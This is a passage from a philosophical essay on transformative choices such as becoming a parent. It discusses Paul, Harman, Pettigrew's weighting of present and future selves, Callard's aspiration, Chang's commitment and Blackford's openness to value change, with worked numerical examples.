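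But it is not obvious that she should leave them out. The mother could reply that loving her son is one of the best things in her life, and that a comparison that ignores it is no fairer than one that includes it. Harman thinks people can recognize the truth about which of two lives is better, but that attachment can get in the way. An anti-realist who denies there is any such truth has to say whose values the comparison should use, since the mother's present values include the attachment and her earlier ones did not.

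### Paul's reply

Paul accepts more reliance on other people's experience than her critics sometimes suggest. Villiger reports that she grants that testimony can sometimes make a transformative choice rational, but only by sacrificing authenticity. Authenticity, as Paul describes it in her book, requires people to value each outcome by imagining it for themselves. She allows an exception when science can predict very accurately how good or bad an experience will be. For example, a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without having tried it, and no one needs to imagine having a leg amputated without anesthetic before deciding against it.

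These exceptions weaken the connection between authenticity and imagination. If overwhelming evidence can replace imagining an outcome, it is unclear why good but imperfect evidence cannot partly replace it. Dougherty and colleagues think Paul has conflated two ways in which a decision can be a person's own. Someone may decide by imagining what each outcome would be like for her, or by asking which outcome would best satisfy her own desires. They think only the second matters for authenticity, and people can do it using other people's reports. For the same reason, they do not find it bizarre that Sally relies on research when she decides against having a child.

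Paul's stronger reply concerns people whose desires would change. In 2019 she quoted the scene in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* in which a man called the Savage rejects a comfortable society and claims "the right to be unhappy". The Savage does not doubt that the people around him are content, but he does not want to become one of them, so better survey data would not change his mind. Similarly, a person could decline a change with an expected value of 5.5 if that figure reflects standards she does not want to acquire, and she cannot learn from testimony how much those standards should count for her now.

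Other critics think that Paul's original problem remains only for an unusual kind of person, whom Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, call a texture fetishist. As Villiger explains the term, the value of an outcome for this person depends very largely on the texture of experiencing it. Learning that most parents are happy would not be enough for her, because two equally happy lives could feel quite different and she would care which one she got. Most people also care about many other things, including their partners, their work and what is morally right, and they can find out about these in advance. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds some truth in Paul's view for a narrow set of cases, in which a person safely tries a new taste and nothing else important is at stake.

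Paul rejects the label and says that caring about what a life would be like shows respect for people's inner lives. How much the two sides really disagree depends partly on how much weight ordinary people give to what an experience would be like, which psychologists can try to measure.

### How people say they decide

Reuter and Messerli surveyed volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to complete small tasks. In a first survey, 81 people named the considerations they would find most important in a transformative choice. The researchers drew up a list of six from the answers and asked new participants to rate the importance of each from 0 to 10. Fifty-three people without children rated how important each would be in deciding whether to have a child.

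Participants in Reuter and Messerli's study of the decision to become a parent gave an average rating of 8.66 to discussing it with their partner, 8.26 to external factors such as cost, and 7.85 to whether parenthood fitted their other goals. Imagining what being a parent would feel like came fourth, at 7.68, although the differences among these four were not statistically significant. When Reuter and Messerli converted each person's ratings into shares of the whole decision, imagining the experience accounted for 17% on average.

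They argue that this leaves plenty of room for rational choice, because an unknown value often cannot change the answer. Suppose a woman gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and the financial considerations are evenly balanced. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575. Not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, even if parenthood would feel terrible. She can therefore choose rationally without knowing what it would feel like. The unknown consideration could outweigh all the others however they turn out only if it had at least half the total weight.

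Reuter and Messerli took each participant's weights and worked through all 32 ways in which the other five considerations could point wholly for or against having a child, because they had not asked which way each one counted. In about 65% of these combinations, what parenthood feels like could not have changed the result. The combinations are hypothetical, and Reuter and Messerli say they did not measure how many people actually decide rationally.

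The 17% is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on how many considerations were listed. If someone rates six considerations as equally important, each gets 16.7% of the weight, whereas each of three would get a third. Participants rated what parenthood feels like as very important, along with several other considerations. This is evidence that few of them were texture fetishists, but it does not show that they regarded the experience as a minor matter.

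Yoonseo Zoh, Paul and Molly Crockett (2024) offer another explanation in *How the Evaluability Bias Shapes Transformative Decisions*, which is that people tend to give less weight to considerations they find hard to evaluate. A prospective parent can look up the cost of childcare but cannot easily judge what loving her child would be like, so she may concentrate on the money even if the love would matter more to her. If so, Paul's problem could itself cause people to give the experience low ratings, and those ratings would not show that people avoid the problem. People who choose this way might reach a clear decision by neglecting something they care about.

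Reuter and Messerli also asked 28 parents to recall how they had decided. Their answers were similar, except that they gave cost less importance. When 39 people considered Paul's vampire offer, they gave the highest rating, 7.18 out of 10, to whether they would be happy to become someone with fundamentally different preferences. People therefore think about how their values might change, at least in a case this strange, but the ratings do not show whether they can predict the change.

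*The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions* (2024), by Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues, proposes a framework for studying real choices, such as whether to emigrate, divorce or report a sexual assault, but does not test how well people make them. It treats a change of self and uncertainty about what an experience will be worth as separate features of such choices, alongside conflicting considerations, irreversibility and risk. The strategies it describes include sampling other people's experiences, as Harman recommends, and dividing the decision into steps, as Ullmann-Margalit advised. It also suggests using software to analyze people's written accounts of their decisions, which could supply details that a list of six ratings leaves out.

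### Predicting feelings and predicting values

Most of the evidence on people's predictions concerns how they will feel. Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which combined earlier studies and found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This challenges Paul's claim that imagination fails specifically for new kinds of experience. But people are often wrong about familiar events too, so the result does not mean that their predictions are good. It also does not show whether they foresee what they will come to care about.

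Villiger quotes a finding that people with serious conditions, from paraplegia to kidney failure, consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when imagining life with the same condition. This supports relying on the testimony of people who have the condition, but the finding has two possible explanations. Healthy people may fail to imagine how much pleasure and interest remains in such a life, or patients may have come to value different things and now judge their lives by new standards. In the first case, a healthy person who listens to patients corrects a mistake about her own future happiness. In the second, she learns that her values would change, but she cannot tell from a well-being rating which values she would have.

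In one well-known study, *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson did ask about values directly. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a smaller experiment, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favorite ten years ago perform now.

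The main comparison is weakened because the predictions and the reports came from different people, and the reports relied on memory. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, the younger group's predictions could be more accurate than they appear. The researchers checked this against a long-running American study that had measured the same people's personalities years apart, and found about as much change as people remembered. Because that check covered personality, it supports the result about values only indirectly. For a stronger test, researchers could measure people's values, ask them to predict what those values will be in ten years, and measure them again then.

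Even if the result holds, it concerns the amount of change over an ordinary decade. It does not show that people would fail to predict the direction of a change or their response to a single event such as having a child. But if people do underestimate how much their values will change, they may not recognize a transformative choice as transformative. They could calculate its expected value from other people's reports, as Dougherty and colleagues suggest, without noticing that those people were judging by values they themselves do not yet share.

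A computer model helps to separate unfamiliar experience from changed values. In *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), Joan Ongchoco and colleagues, including Paul, trained a simulated agent to navigate a two-dimensional world and then moved it to a new one. If the new world was a larger two-dimensional one, the agent could build on what it already knew. If the new world had three dimensions, learning was more like starting from scratch. They propose this second kind of learning as a measurable sign that an experience is epistemically transformative. On this account, the kindergarten teacher who becomes a father is more like the agent in the larger two-dimensional world, while Mary seeing red for the first time may be more like the agent in three dimensions.

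The model represents what an agent has to learn, not a change in what it wants. A similar measure might one day show that parenthood is less unfamiliar than Paul believes, but it would not settle what a person should do if she knew exactly how her values would change and disliked the change.

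## Weighing present values against later ones

Suppose a woman with no children does know how having a child would change her values. She values remaining childless at 8 now and knows she would still value it at 8 in ten years, because her values would stay the same. She values having a child at only 4 now, but she knows that if she has one, her values will change and she will value that life at 9 in ten years.

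| | Worth to her present self | Worth to the later self who lives it |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining childless | 8 | 8 |
| Having a child | 4 | 9 |

Paul's argument about unknown subjective value no longer applies because the woman has all the numbers, but she still has to decide which to use.

### Four rules

If she goes by her present values, she stays childless, because 8 is more than 4. This rule lets people stand by what they care about, but it can look foolish when only their tastes will change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it and he hated it. The reply is funny because the brother wants his food to taste good, and by then broccoli would, so his present values, properly described, already favor learning to like it.

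Other changes are harder to describe this way. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and with those values she would find police work frustrating. But police training would probably make her value conformity much more, and she would then be a little more satisfied than she would have been in conservation. There is no obvious equivalent of good taste that she values throughout. One could say she always values getting whatever she endorses at the time, but that amounts to a different rule, under which she picks the life that will best satisfy the values she has while living it.

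Under that second rule, the childless woman should have a child, because 9 is more than 8. Pettigrew objects that the rule makes it too easy to give up one's values, since a person would have to accept even a drastic change for a slight gain in satisfaction. He also describes Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but has learned from other writers that she will stop caring about this once the book is finished. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it seems perfectly reasonable for her to write the novel.

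If the woman consults her later values by asking which life she will prefer when she looks back, she may get no answer, because those values depend on what she chooses. She would prefer parenthood if she became a parent and childlessness if she did not.

A more cautious person might change only if she favors the change now and would also favor it afterwards. An advantage of this rule is that she needs to know only how each self ranks the options, not how strongly each feels. The woman would stay childless, since her present self objects to having a child. But even a slight objection becomes a veto. If a child were worth 7.9 to her now and 50 later, she would still have to refuse.

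Requiring present and later selves to agree also works only if one option is treated as a default that needs no agreement. In most cases, that default will be staying the same. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would later wish she had not written it. If she does not write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Neither option has the approval of both her present and her later self.

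Meta-preferences can help in some cases. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a wittier friend. Pettigrew does not think that such preferences should always take priority. If someone prefers to be childless but wishes she wanted a child, her attitudes conflict, and she could resolve this by dropping the wish.

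### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew's own rule combines the values of different selves. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is its chief executive, and makes decisions on behalf of them all. To value a possible life, she takes the value that each self in that life would place on it, multiplies it by a weight for that self, and adds up the results. The weights within each life add up to 1. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she calculates an expected value from these totals, using the probabilities she assigns now:

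value of an option = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ wₛᵢ × Uₛᵢ

Here P(s) is the probability of outcome s if she takes that option, wₛᵢ is the weight of self i in that outcome, and Uₛᵢ is how much that self values the outcome.

The woman in the example has no uncertainty and only two selves to consider. If her present self has weight a, her later self has weight 1 − a:

Remaining childless: 8a + 8(1 − a) = 8

Having a child: 4a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 5a

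She should have the child if 9 − 5a is more than 8, that is, if a is below 0.2. With equal weights, having the child scores only 6.5, so she should stay childless. The answer changes only if her later self counts more than four times as much as her present self. That weighting is not absurd, because she might spend forty years as a parent and has only a short time left with her present values.

Pettigrew's rule includes using present values alone (a = 1) and using later values alone (a = 0) as extreme cases. Unlike the agreement rule, it takes account of how much each self cares, but this requires the woman to compare the strength of her desires before and after the change.

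### Comparing the two scales

Decision theorists can measure the strength of a person's desires by the gambles she would accept. Suppose the woman gives 0 to the worst life she can think of and 10 to the best. If having a child for certain seems to her exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best life and a 60% chance of the worst, then having a child is worth 4. But the endpoints are arbitrary, both on this scale and on the one she uses as a parent. A scale from −100 to 100 would describe her preferences equally well. Her choices among gambles before and after the change therefore cannot show that the parent's 9 represents a stronger desire than the childless woman's 8.

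Doubling every number on the parent's scale leaves all the parent's preferences the same, but having a child is now worth 18 to her:

4a + 18(1 − a) = 18 − 14a

This is more than 8 whenever a is below about 0.71, so with equal weights the woman should now have the child. Pettigrew compares mixing scales in this way to calculating the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in the northern hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the southern.

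Moving the zero point is also a problem. If the woman adds 5 to everything the parent values, instead of doubling it, having a child is worth 14 to the parent and the threshold is 0.6. In a group whose members stay the same whatever they decide, this would make no difference, because every option would gain the same number of points. But the parent exists only if the woman has the child, so only that option gains.

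Pettigrew considers several ways of matching the scales and rejects most of them. One method scores everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, but a man could then raise the score of his lemon ice cream just by imagining worse tortures. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that people compare others' desires by putting themselves in their place, but a childless person may be unable to do this for the parent she would become.

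Another idea is to find something that both selves value equally. Aneri might say that chocolate ice cream matters as much to her after she joins the police as it did before. However, a complete description of any life in which she eats it also includes her job, and she now values all such lives differently. The amount that ice cream adds to a life has stayed the same, which can show how large a point is on each scale but not where zero is.

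Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in value. Suppose the childless woman gives 8 to her present life, 3 to the same life with a job she hates, and 4 to parenthood. If, as a parent, she could tell that her valuation of parenthood had risen by as much as the gap she used to see between the first two, it must have risen by 5 points, to 9. A second match, for another outcome, would fix the rest of the parent's scale. She does not need to know how intense any desire is in absolute terms. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask people to make such comparisons, but the woman needs the answer before she has changed. She could ask other parents how much their values changed, but she would then have to assume that hers will change as much.

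The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different approach, proposed in 2015 by R. A. Briggs, whom Pettigrew credits with first raising the problem of comparing selves. As the encyclopedia describes it, the proposal gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but not to her present preferences over her future ones. On this view, a woman who stays childless need not worry about the preferences she would have had as a parent. But while she is still deciding, either set of later preferences could become actual, depending on her choice.

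Paul objected in 2022 to combining selves at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thinks Pettigrew wrongly treats a person's future self as a third party. Pettigrew invites this objection when he writes, in a piece for Cardiff University, that he should treat himself as a collection of selves with different values, not as a single unified person who makes a decision and lives through its consequences. Elsewhere he adds that a person is also one enduring thing, as a university is, so he does not have to claim that someone who becomes a parent is literally a different person afterward.

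The comparison with a corporation is incomplete because a chief executive weighs the interests of people who work for the company, whereas the woman is wondering whether to become the person whose interests she is weighing. Her choice also determines which later self will exist. A company that replaced its dissatisfied staff with easier-to-please people would raise average satisfaction, but the original staff would have good reason to complain.

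### How much weight a changed self should get

Pettigrew recognizes this danger. Suppose a woman assigns a value of 2 to the oppressive society she lives in. Through activism she could make it less oppressive and worth 4 to her, or she could train herself to approve of it as it is. If her past, present and future selves have equal weight, she should train herself to approve whenever her future self would rate the unchanged society above 8, because the average would then exceed (2 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 4. Pettigrew thinks this conclusion can be monstrous. The woman could give no weight to any self who approves of oppression, but that would not address milder cases in which people merely seem to have sold out.

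He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values on the relevant matters are closer to one's present values. In one version of Aneri's case, police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to the officer she would become, while conservation is worth 6 to her throughout. She should join the police only if the officer gets more than a quarter of the total weight. The officer gets less weight the more Aneri's values would have to change, so a larger change makes that threshold harder to reach.

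The same idea applies when a person's values will change whatever he does. For example, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. A stronger future desire for the portraits would not change this, because it would move Fernando's future values further from his present ones, and they would therefore get less weight.

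Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the strictly rational part of the theory does not require Fernando to choose these weights. They only have to add up to 1, so he can justify either decision. She also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows she will want to give to charity when she retires. If closeness to present values determines the weights, Fernanda should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her retired self because that self's values are morally better, and that Pettigrew's theory allows this.

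A moral realist can easily accept Burri's suggestion. An anti-realist can accept it too if Fernanda already admires generous people, because her present values then favor the later ones. If she does not admire them, she would have to rely on values she does not yet have, or on someone else's.

### Being glad afterwards

People often skip the weighing and ask whether they will be glad they made the choice. This can be good reasoning, as it was for the student deciding whether to study. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, looks for a principle that might justify this reasoning.

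One candidate is a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later prefer it, that this preference will be reasonable, and that she will be at least as well informed and as good a judge by then. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, because a future self who knows at least as much can serve as an expert. Harman replies that beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer can change when a person comes to love someone.

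One of Harman's examples is a couple deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. They foresee that if they refuse, they will love the deaf adult he becomes and will not wish he were different. Harman thinks that a love they do not yet feel gives them no reason to refuse now, as in the case of the fourteen-year-old girl. She also thinks hearing would be better for him, though she admits this is controversial. Her objection to the couple's reasoning does not depend on this, since they could expect to be just as glad if he had the implant and became a different adult.

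Harman's point also applies to choices that don't involve attachment to a particular person. She imagines considering whether to join the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now doesn't mind being what others call lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those traits. She thinks her future approval is no reason to join. This example is closer to the typical transformative choice than her examples about children, because her standards themselves would change.

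Harman also rejects the idea that people cannot go wrong when they expect to be glad either way. The fourteen-year-old would be glad to have had the baby and would also be glad to have waited, but it would still be unreasonable for her to have a baby now.

Pettigrew goes further and says that asking whether someone would be glad of their choice always involves the wrong comparison. Suppose the woman in the first example became a parent and rated parenthood at 9 and childlessness at 2. She would prefer parenthood by 7 points. If she stayed childless, she would still rate childlessness at 8 and parenthood at 4, so she would prefer childlessness by 4 points. Pettigrew's calculation uses only the parent's 9 for parenthood and the childless woman's 8 for childlessness, so neither margin matters.

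He illustrates the mistake with two menus. The first offers lemon sorbet and a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers chocolate ice cream and a pill that makes the diner hate both desserts, but hate chocolate slightly less. If the diner orders the second menu, he will be glad he did not get lemon, but he will have eaten something he hates. He should order the first, even though he will wish he had the chocolate instead.

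### When the change produces the approval

Even if gladness is not what makes a choice right, it might be evidence that the choice was right. How strong this evidence is depends on whether people would approve anyway, as Paul's lobotomy patients would. Suppose that 95% of those for whom a change is good, by standards the chooser accepts now, approve of it afterwards. Suppose also that the change alters people so thoroughly that 90% of those for whom it is bad approve of it too. If she starts out thinking it equally likely to be good or bad for her, and then learns that she will approve, the probability that it is good becomes:

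0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

She has learned almost nothing from her approval. If only 30% of the second group approved, the probability would rise to 0.76. In the original case, regret would be more informative than approval because it is rarer. Only 5% of the first group and 10% of the second regret the change, so learning that she will regret it would lower the probability to 0.33.

The same weakness affects a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything. Under this test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers judge it legitimate. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's 2019 worry that someone nudged into a personally transformative experience may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed his values. A government could pass the test by choosing nudges that turn people into supporters.

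A changed person may also be a poor judge of what she gave up. The philosopher Olivia Bailey argues that when people's emotional outlook changes, they risk forgetting what their old experiences were like, and may no longer understand why their old feelings made sense. An adult who rereads a book she loved as a child may remember loving it but no longer see what there was to love. Similarly, someone who finds trees boring can predict that giant sequoias will fill his friends with awe, but cannot see for himself why awe is a fitting response.

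If Bailey is right, having lived both lives does not make someone an impartial judge between them. Harman recommends trusting a mother who can describe what she gave up to have a child. On Bailey's account, the mother might list her lost evenings and ambitions accurately and still have no sense of why they once mattered so much. This is also a problem for Pettigrew's way of matching scales, because the parent has to compare the rise in how much she values parenthood with the gap in value she used to see between two lives.

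The loss makes the woman's later approval less informative, because someone who cannot appreciate what she has lost will rarely regret it. This does not mean that her present values should take priority, since her present self may be equally unable to see what is good about being a parent.

### Whether the later self is still the same person

All of this assumes the later self's satisfaction benefits the woman who is deciding. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman casts doubt on this. The nobleman, a nineteenth-century socialist, will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and that only his wife can cancel. Because he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, he asks her to promise never to cancel it, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." Years later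 he does lose them, and asks her to cancel the document.

Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit concludes that the older man is not, in an ethically important sense, the person she made the promise to, and so cannot release her.

The peasants complicate the example, because they benefit if she refuses, whether or not her husband is still the same person. One can reverse the story, as Burri did with Fernando's. Suppose a greedy young nobleman makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, but later becomes a socialist and asks her to release him. His values have changed just as much, but it is harder to believe she must refuse. If so, sympathy for the young socialist's cause explains at least part of the reaction to Parfit's story.

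Psychologists have studied which changes people think would make them someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes work by Strohminger and Nichols (2014), which suggests that people regard moral traits and personality as most central to who they are. Molouki and colleagues (2020) found further support for this, and also found that a change seems more drastic if it affects something people think shapes much of the rest of their lives, as being a philosopher might. People also regard unwanted changes and changes for the worse as more drastic than improvements, because they expect to change for the better.

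These findings fit the young Russian well, who expects to lose moral ideals and does not want to. They also suggest that he might have described the opposite change as growth. The studies show what people believe about identity, and those beliefs seem to depend partly on whether they approve of the change. If the woman sets her later self's weight by asking "Would she still be me?" and disapproves of what she would become, she may therefore count her disapproval twice, first by giving that life a low present value and then by giving the later self a low weight.

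Parenthood may not change a person enough to raise this issue. A new mother's priorities may change, but she is usually about as honest and kind as she was before. By the standards people used in these studies, she would probably still be the same person. A religious conversion could change someone's moral character more than parenthood does.

Chan (2019) applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Chan distinguishes being the same person metaphysically from having the same practical identity, which includes one's core preferences and goals. Self-interest depends on practical identity. If faith would give a non-believer a new practical identity, the believer's happiness would not benefit the non-believer, however great it was. Similarly, if parenthood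 changed the woman deeply enough, the 9 points would go to someone else. She might still want that person to exist and be happy, but not out of self-interest.

Chan's view is more convincing about the satisfaction of a person's values than about pleasure and pain. The young Russian can sensibly deny that he would benefit if a landowner with his name kept the estates. But if he learned that he could now prevent a painful illness the landowner would otherwise suffer, he would hardly regard it as another man's problem.

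## Endorsing a change through aspiration, commitment or openness

To compare her present self with a later one, a person needs some idea of what the later self will value. Without it, she may still have grounds for endorsing a change. She may be working toward a value she partly understands, she may be able to make an option right for her by committing to it, or she may simply want her values to develop. All three grounds have defenders, and they differ in how much she has to know beforehand.

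### Learning to love music

The philosopher Agnes Callard studies people who try to care about something that does not yet matter to them. Her main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. The best reason for taking the class is the value of the music, but she cannot fully appreciate that value until the class has taught her to.

Callard reserves the word "aspiration" for working toward a new value for its own sake, before one fully grasps it. Not every deliberate change of taste qualifies. Callard was once a vegetarian, and on a visit to relatives in Hungary she kept refusing the meat dishes they had cooked. She valued being a good guest, so she set about learning to enjoy meat. She knew what she would gain, because hospitality mattered to her before and after the change. A student who took the music class to relax after work or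 to impress her boss would also know in advance what she would gain.

An aspirant acts on proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons aimed at a value she only dimly grasps. As Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone with such a reason knows that her appreciation of the value is defective and wants to improve it. Callard also argues that she could not arrive at this reason by working out what her current desires require, because she is trying to acquire a new value.

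Suppose the student finds most classical music boring, but a friend's enthusiasm and one passage she likes suggest that she is missing something, so she enrolls in the class. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a version of the case in which she has to work to stay awake and attentive at symphonies. She may promise herself dessert for sitting through one, or try to get a better grade than a classmate. She knows that these are not the right reasons to listen to music. But unlike a student who only wanted the grade, she would give up these incentives if they stopped helping her to love the music.

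After some months she recognizes a theme when it returns in another key, and realizes she had been waiting for it. She also finds that she was partly wrong to look for soothing music, since much of what she now likes is the tension. Eventually she goes to a concert with no grade or dessert as a reward. The music moves her, and she rearranges her week to hear the piece again, which she thinks it deserves. She can now state the reason she could only hint at when she enrolled. These details are illustrative, but in Callard's account, too, the early reason is a placeholder for a better one.

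Parenthood may fit this pattern better than it first appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard thinks the change is less sudden than people assume, because prospective parents often think hard about the decision and learn all they can. A couple's decision to try for a child comes partway through a longer process.

Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, doubts that any of this requires a new kind of reason. He complains that Callard's student never seems to want to listen to music, and that Callard treats her partial understanding as ignorance. Wolfson thinks an aspirant is like the lover in Plato's *Symposium*, who is between ignorance and wisdom because he has encountered something beautiful but does not fully grasp it. If the student has already enjoyed a little music, she can keep going because she wants more of it, which is an ordinary reason.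 Callard could reply that one enjoyable passage hardly justifies a year of concerts, and that the student is relying on there being something much better that she cannot yet hear.

That dispute matters less when nobody can foresee what a change will involve, because Callard and Wolfson both require the student to have some grasp of music. Suppose instead that a machine will give someone a new value, and nobody can tell her even what it will be about. She has nothing to practice, no passage she already likes, and no teacher to tell her whether she is getting closer. Unlike the music student, she could not find out along the way that she had been looking for the wrong thing. Aspiration therefore cannot justify a wholly unforeseen change, because it requires a partial grasp of what the change will involve.

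Aspiration also does not show that a value is worth acquiring. A young man may aspire to become a fanatic, working patiently with help from mentors and a dim sense of the purity he hopes to reach. In the interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), Callard says her theory does not tell people which end states are worth aspiring to. A moral realist can say the young man is mistaken about what is valuable, but an anti-realist has to judge his project by values that somebody holds, and his own values may support it.

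### Creating a reason by committing

Callard's aspirant responds to a value that she takes to exist already, but Ruth Chang thinks that people can also create some of their reasons. In *Transformative Choices* (2015), Chang distinguishes two ways in which a choice can transform someone. In an event-based transformative choice, a later event transforms the person, as when military training changes a cadet. In a choice-based one, making the choice itself transforms the person. Chang thinks that a Hollywood plastic surgeon's decision to give up her luxuries and volunteer in a war zone may change who she is, apart from anything that happens to her there.

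Chang describes who someone is in terms of that person's reasons, which come from two sources. A mother has a "given" reason to buy her daughter a toy if it would make the girl feel safe and happy. If the mother has also committed herself to her daughter's needs and interests, the commitment gives her a second, "will-based" reason to buy it. On Chang's view, people can't justify just any choice by committing to it, because given reasons take priority. If the toy would be bad for the girl, the mother shouldn't buy it, whatever she has committed to. Will-based reasons can settle a choice only when the given reasons have "run out".

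This happens when two options are on a par, meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose having a child and remaining childless were each worth 8 to a woman. A part-time nanny worth half a point would raise having a child to 8.5, which should settle the choice. For many people it would not, so Chang concludes that the two lives were not equal. If they are on a par, the woman can commit to a feature of one life, such as forming a bond with a child. She may then have most reason to have the child, and she has become someone for whom this is true.

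She could also drift into parenthood because all her friends are having children, or "plump" for it arbitrarily. Parenthood might still transform her, but in Chang's view this would be something that happened to her, not something she did. Ullmann-Margalit holds that people make big decisions by picking, whereas Chang thinks a person whose existing reasons favor neither option can supply a new one.

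Commitment helps less if the person does not know what she is choosing. A small improvement to an option may also fail to settle the matter when she has no idea how good the option is, so she cannot use the nanny test to tell parity from ignorance. The difference matters because, for Chang, a person's reasons depend on how things are and not only on what she believes. Suppose a stranger offers a woman a pill that will change her values in some unknown way and would in fact ruin her life. Even if she puts her whole will behind taking it, she still has most reason to refuse. She also has very little to commit to beyond becoming whatever the pill makes her, whereas a prospective mother can commit to a bond with her child.

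Chang herself thinks such complete ignorance is rare, for much the same reasons as Dougherty and colleagues. She makes an exception for experiences that consist only of using a basic ability no human has ever had, such as moving from place to place by thought alone, and perhaps for becoming a vampire.

Even with familiar choices, making a commitment does not settle whether everything that follows from it is good. Chang suspects that many transformative choices are mixed, in that the choice changes the person in one way and later events change her in others. A woman who commits to having a child may find two years later that she no longer cares about the career she had planned to keep. Her commitment gave her a reason to have the child, but no way to judge whether this second change would be welcome.

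### Wanting one's values to change

Chang also points out that a person's present preferences can take account of her expected future ones. A woman who now dreads having a child may learn that she might be ecstatic as a parent and decide that the risk is worth taking. Her present values then favor a change in themselves. Russell Blackford thinks that many people's values already include this kind of openness to change.

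Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, discusses radical enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities or lifespans far beyond what is now possible. The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes it, partly because enhanced people would come to value different things, and might therefore be glad of a decision that was wrong by their earlier values. Blackford finds it plausible that people can only choose by their present values. But he replies that a change of values would be straightforwardly bad only if people now valued keeping their values as they are, and he doubts that most do. Children generally want to grow up, even if they sense that adults have different priorities. People train as doctors or join the army even though they can expect to lose some of their present values.

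An anti-realist can accept this argument, because it relies on a meta-preference rather than moral truth. Blackford himself doubts that any values have objective authority. But someone who cares most about staying as she is has no such reason to allow change.

Blackford also argues from history that if earlier generations could have foreseen how values would change, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old justifications for war. This is a good reason to doubt that one's own values cannot be improved. It is weaker evidence that unforeseen change tends to be good, because the changes themselves helped lead people to approve of them.

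Blackford recognizes that openness to change covers familiar changes better than unfamiliar ones. He borrows Callard's contrast between aspiration and adventure. Someone who trains as a doctor aspires to a role that she has seen other people fill. A young American who travels to Europe to "find herself" is on an adventure, with no particular result in mind. Blackford thinks that radical enhancement would at present be a high-risk adventure, because nobody has been through it and there are no mentors or role models. He takes this as a reason to hesitate, but not to rule enhancement out forever.

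The line between aspiration and openness is not sharp. Callard describes college as an in-between case, since many students have never heard of the subject they will come to love. Unlike the music student, they cannot name the value they are after, but they can say more about it as they go along. If the traveler in Europe discovers an interest in architecture and starts to pursue it, her adventure becomes an aspiration, though when she sets out she has only a willingness to change.

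### What a wish for growth leaves open

Being willing to change gives a person no reason to choose one change over another. Suppose a woman values growth at 10 points and can have one of two treatments, A or B, each of which would permanently change her values in ways nobody can predict. Both treatments score 10, while staying as she is scores 0. She has a reason to take one of them but no reason to prefer either, and Paul's appeal to revelation has the same problem. If she prefers more growth to less, and growth just means change, she would have to choose whichever treatment altered her more. If growth means change for the better, she needs a standard for what is better.

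A preference for change as such would also support changes she now finds abhorrent. It would count in favor of treatment A even if the treatment would make her enjoy cruelty. She cannot solve this by deferring to her later self, because that self might believe she had outgrown her old squeamishness. The preference therefore needs limits, which have to come from her present values.

Suppose she counts becoming cruel as a loss of 1,000 points. If *p* is the probability that a treatment would make her cruel, its value to her is:

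10 − 1000*p*

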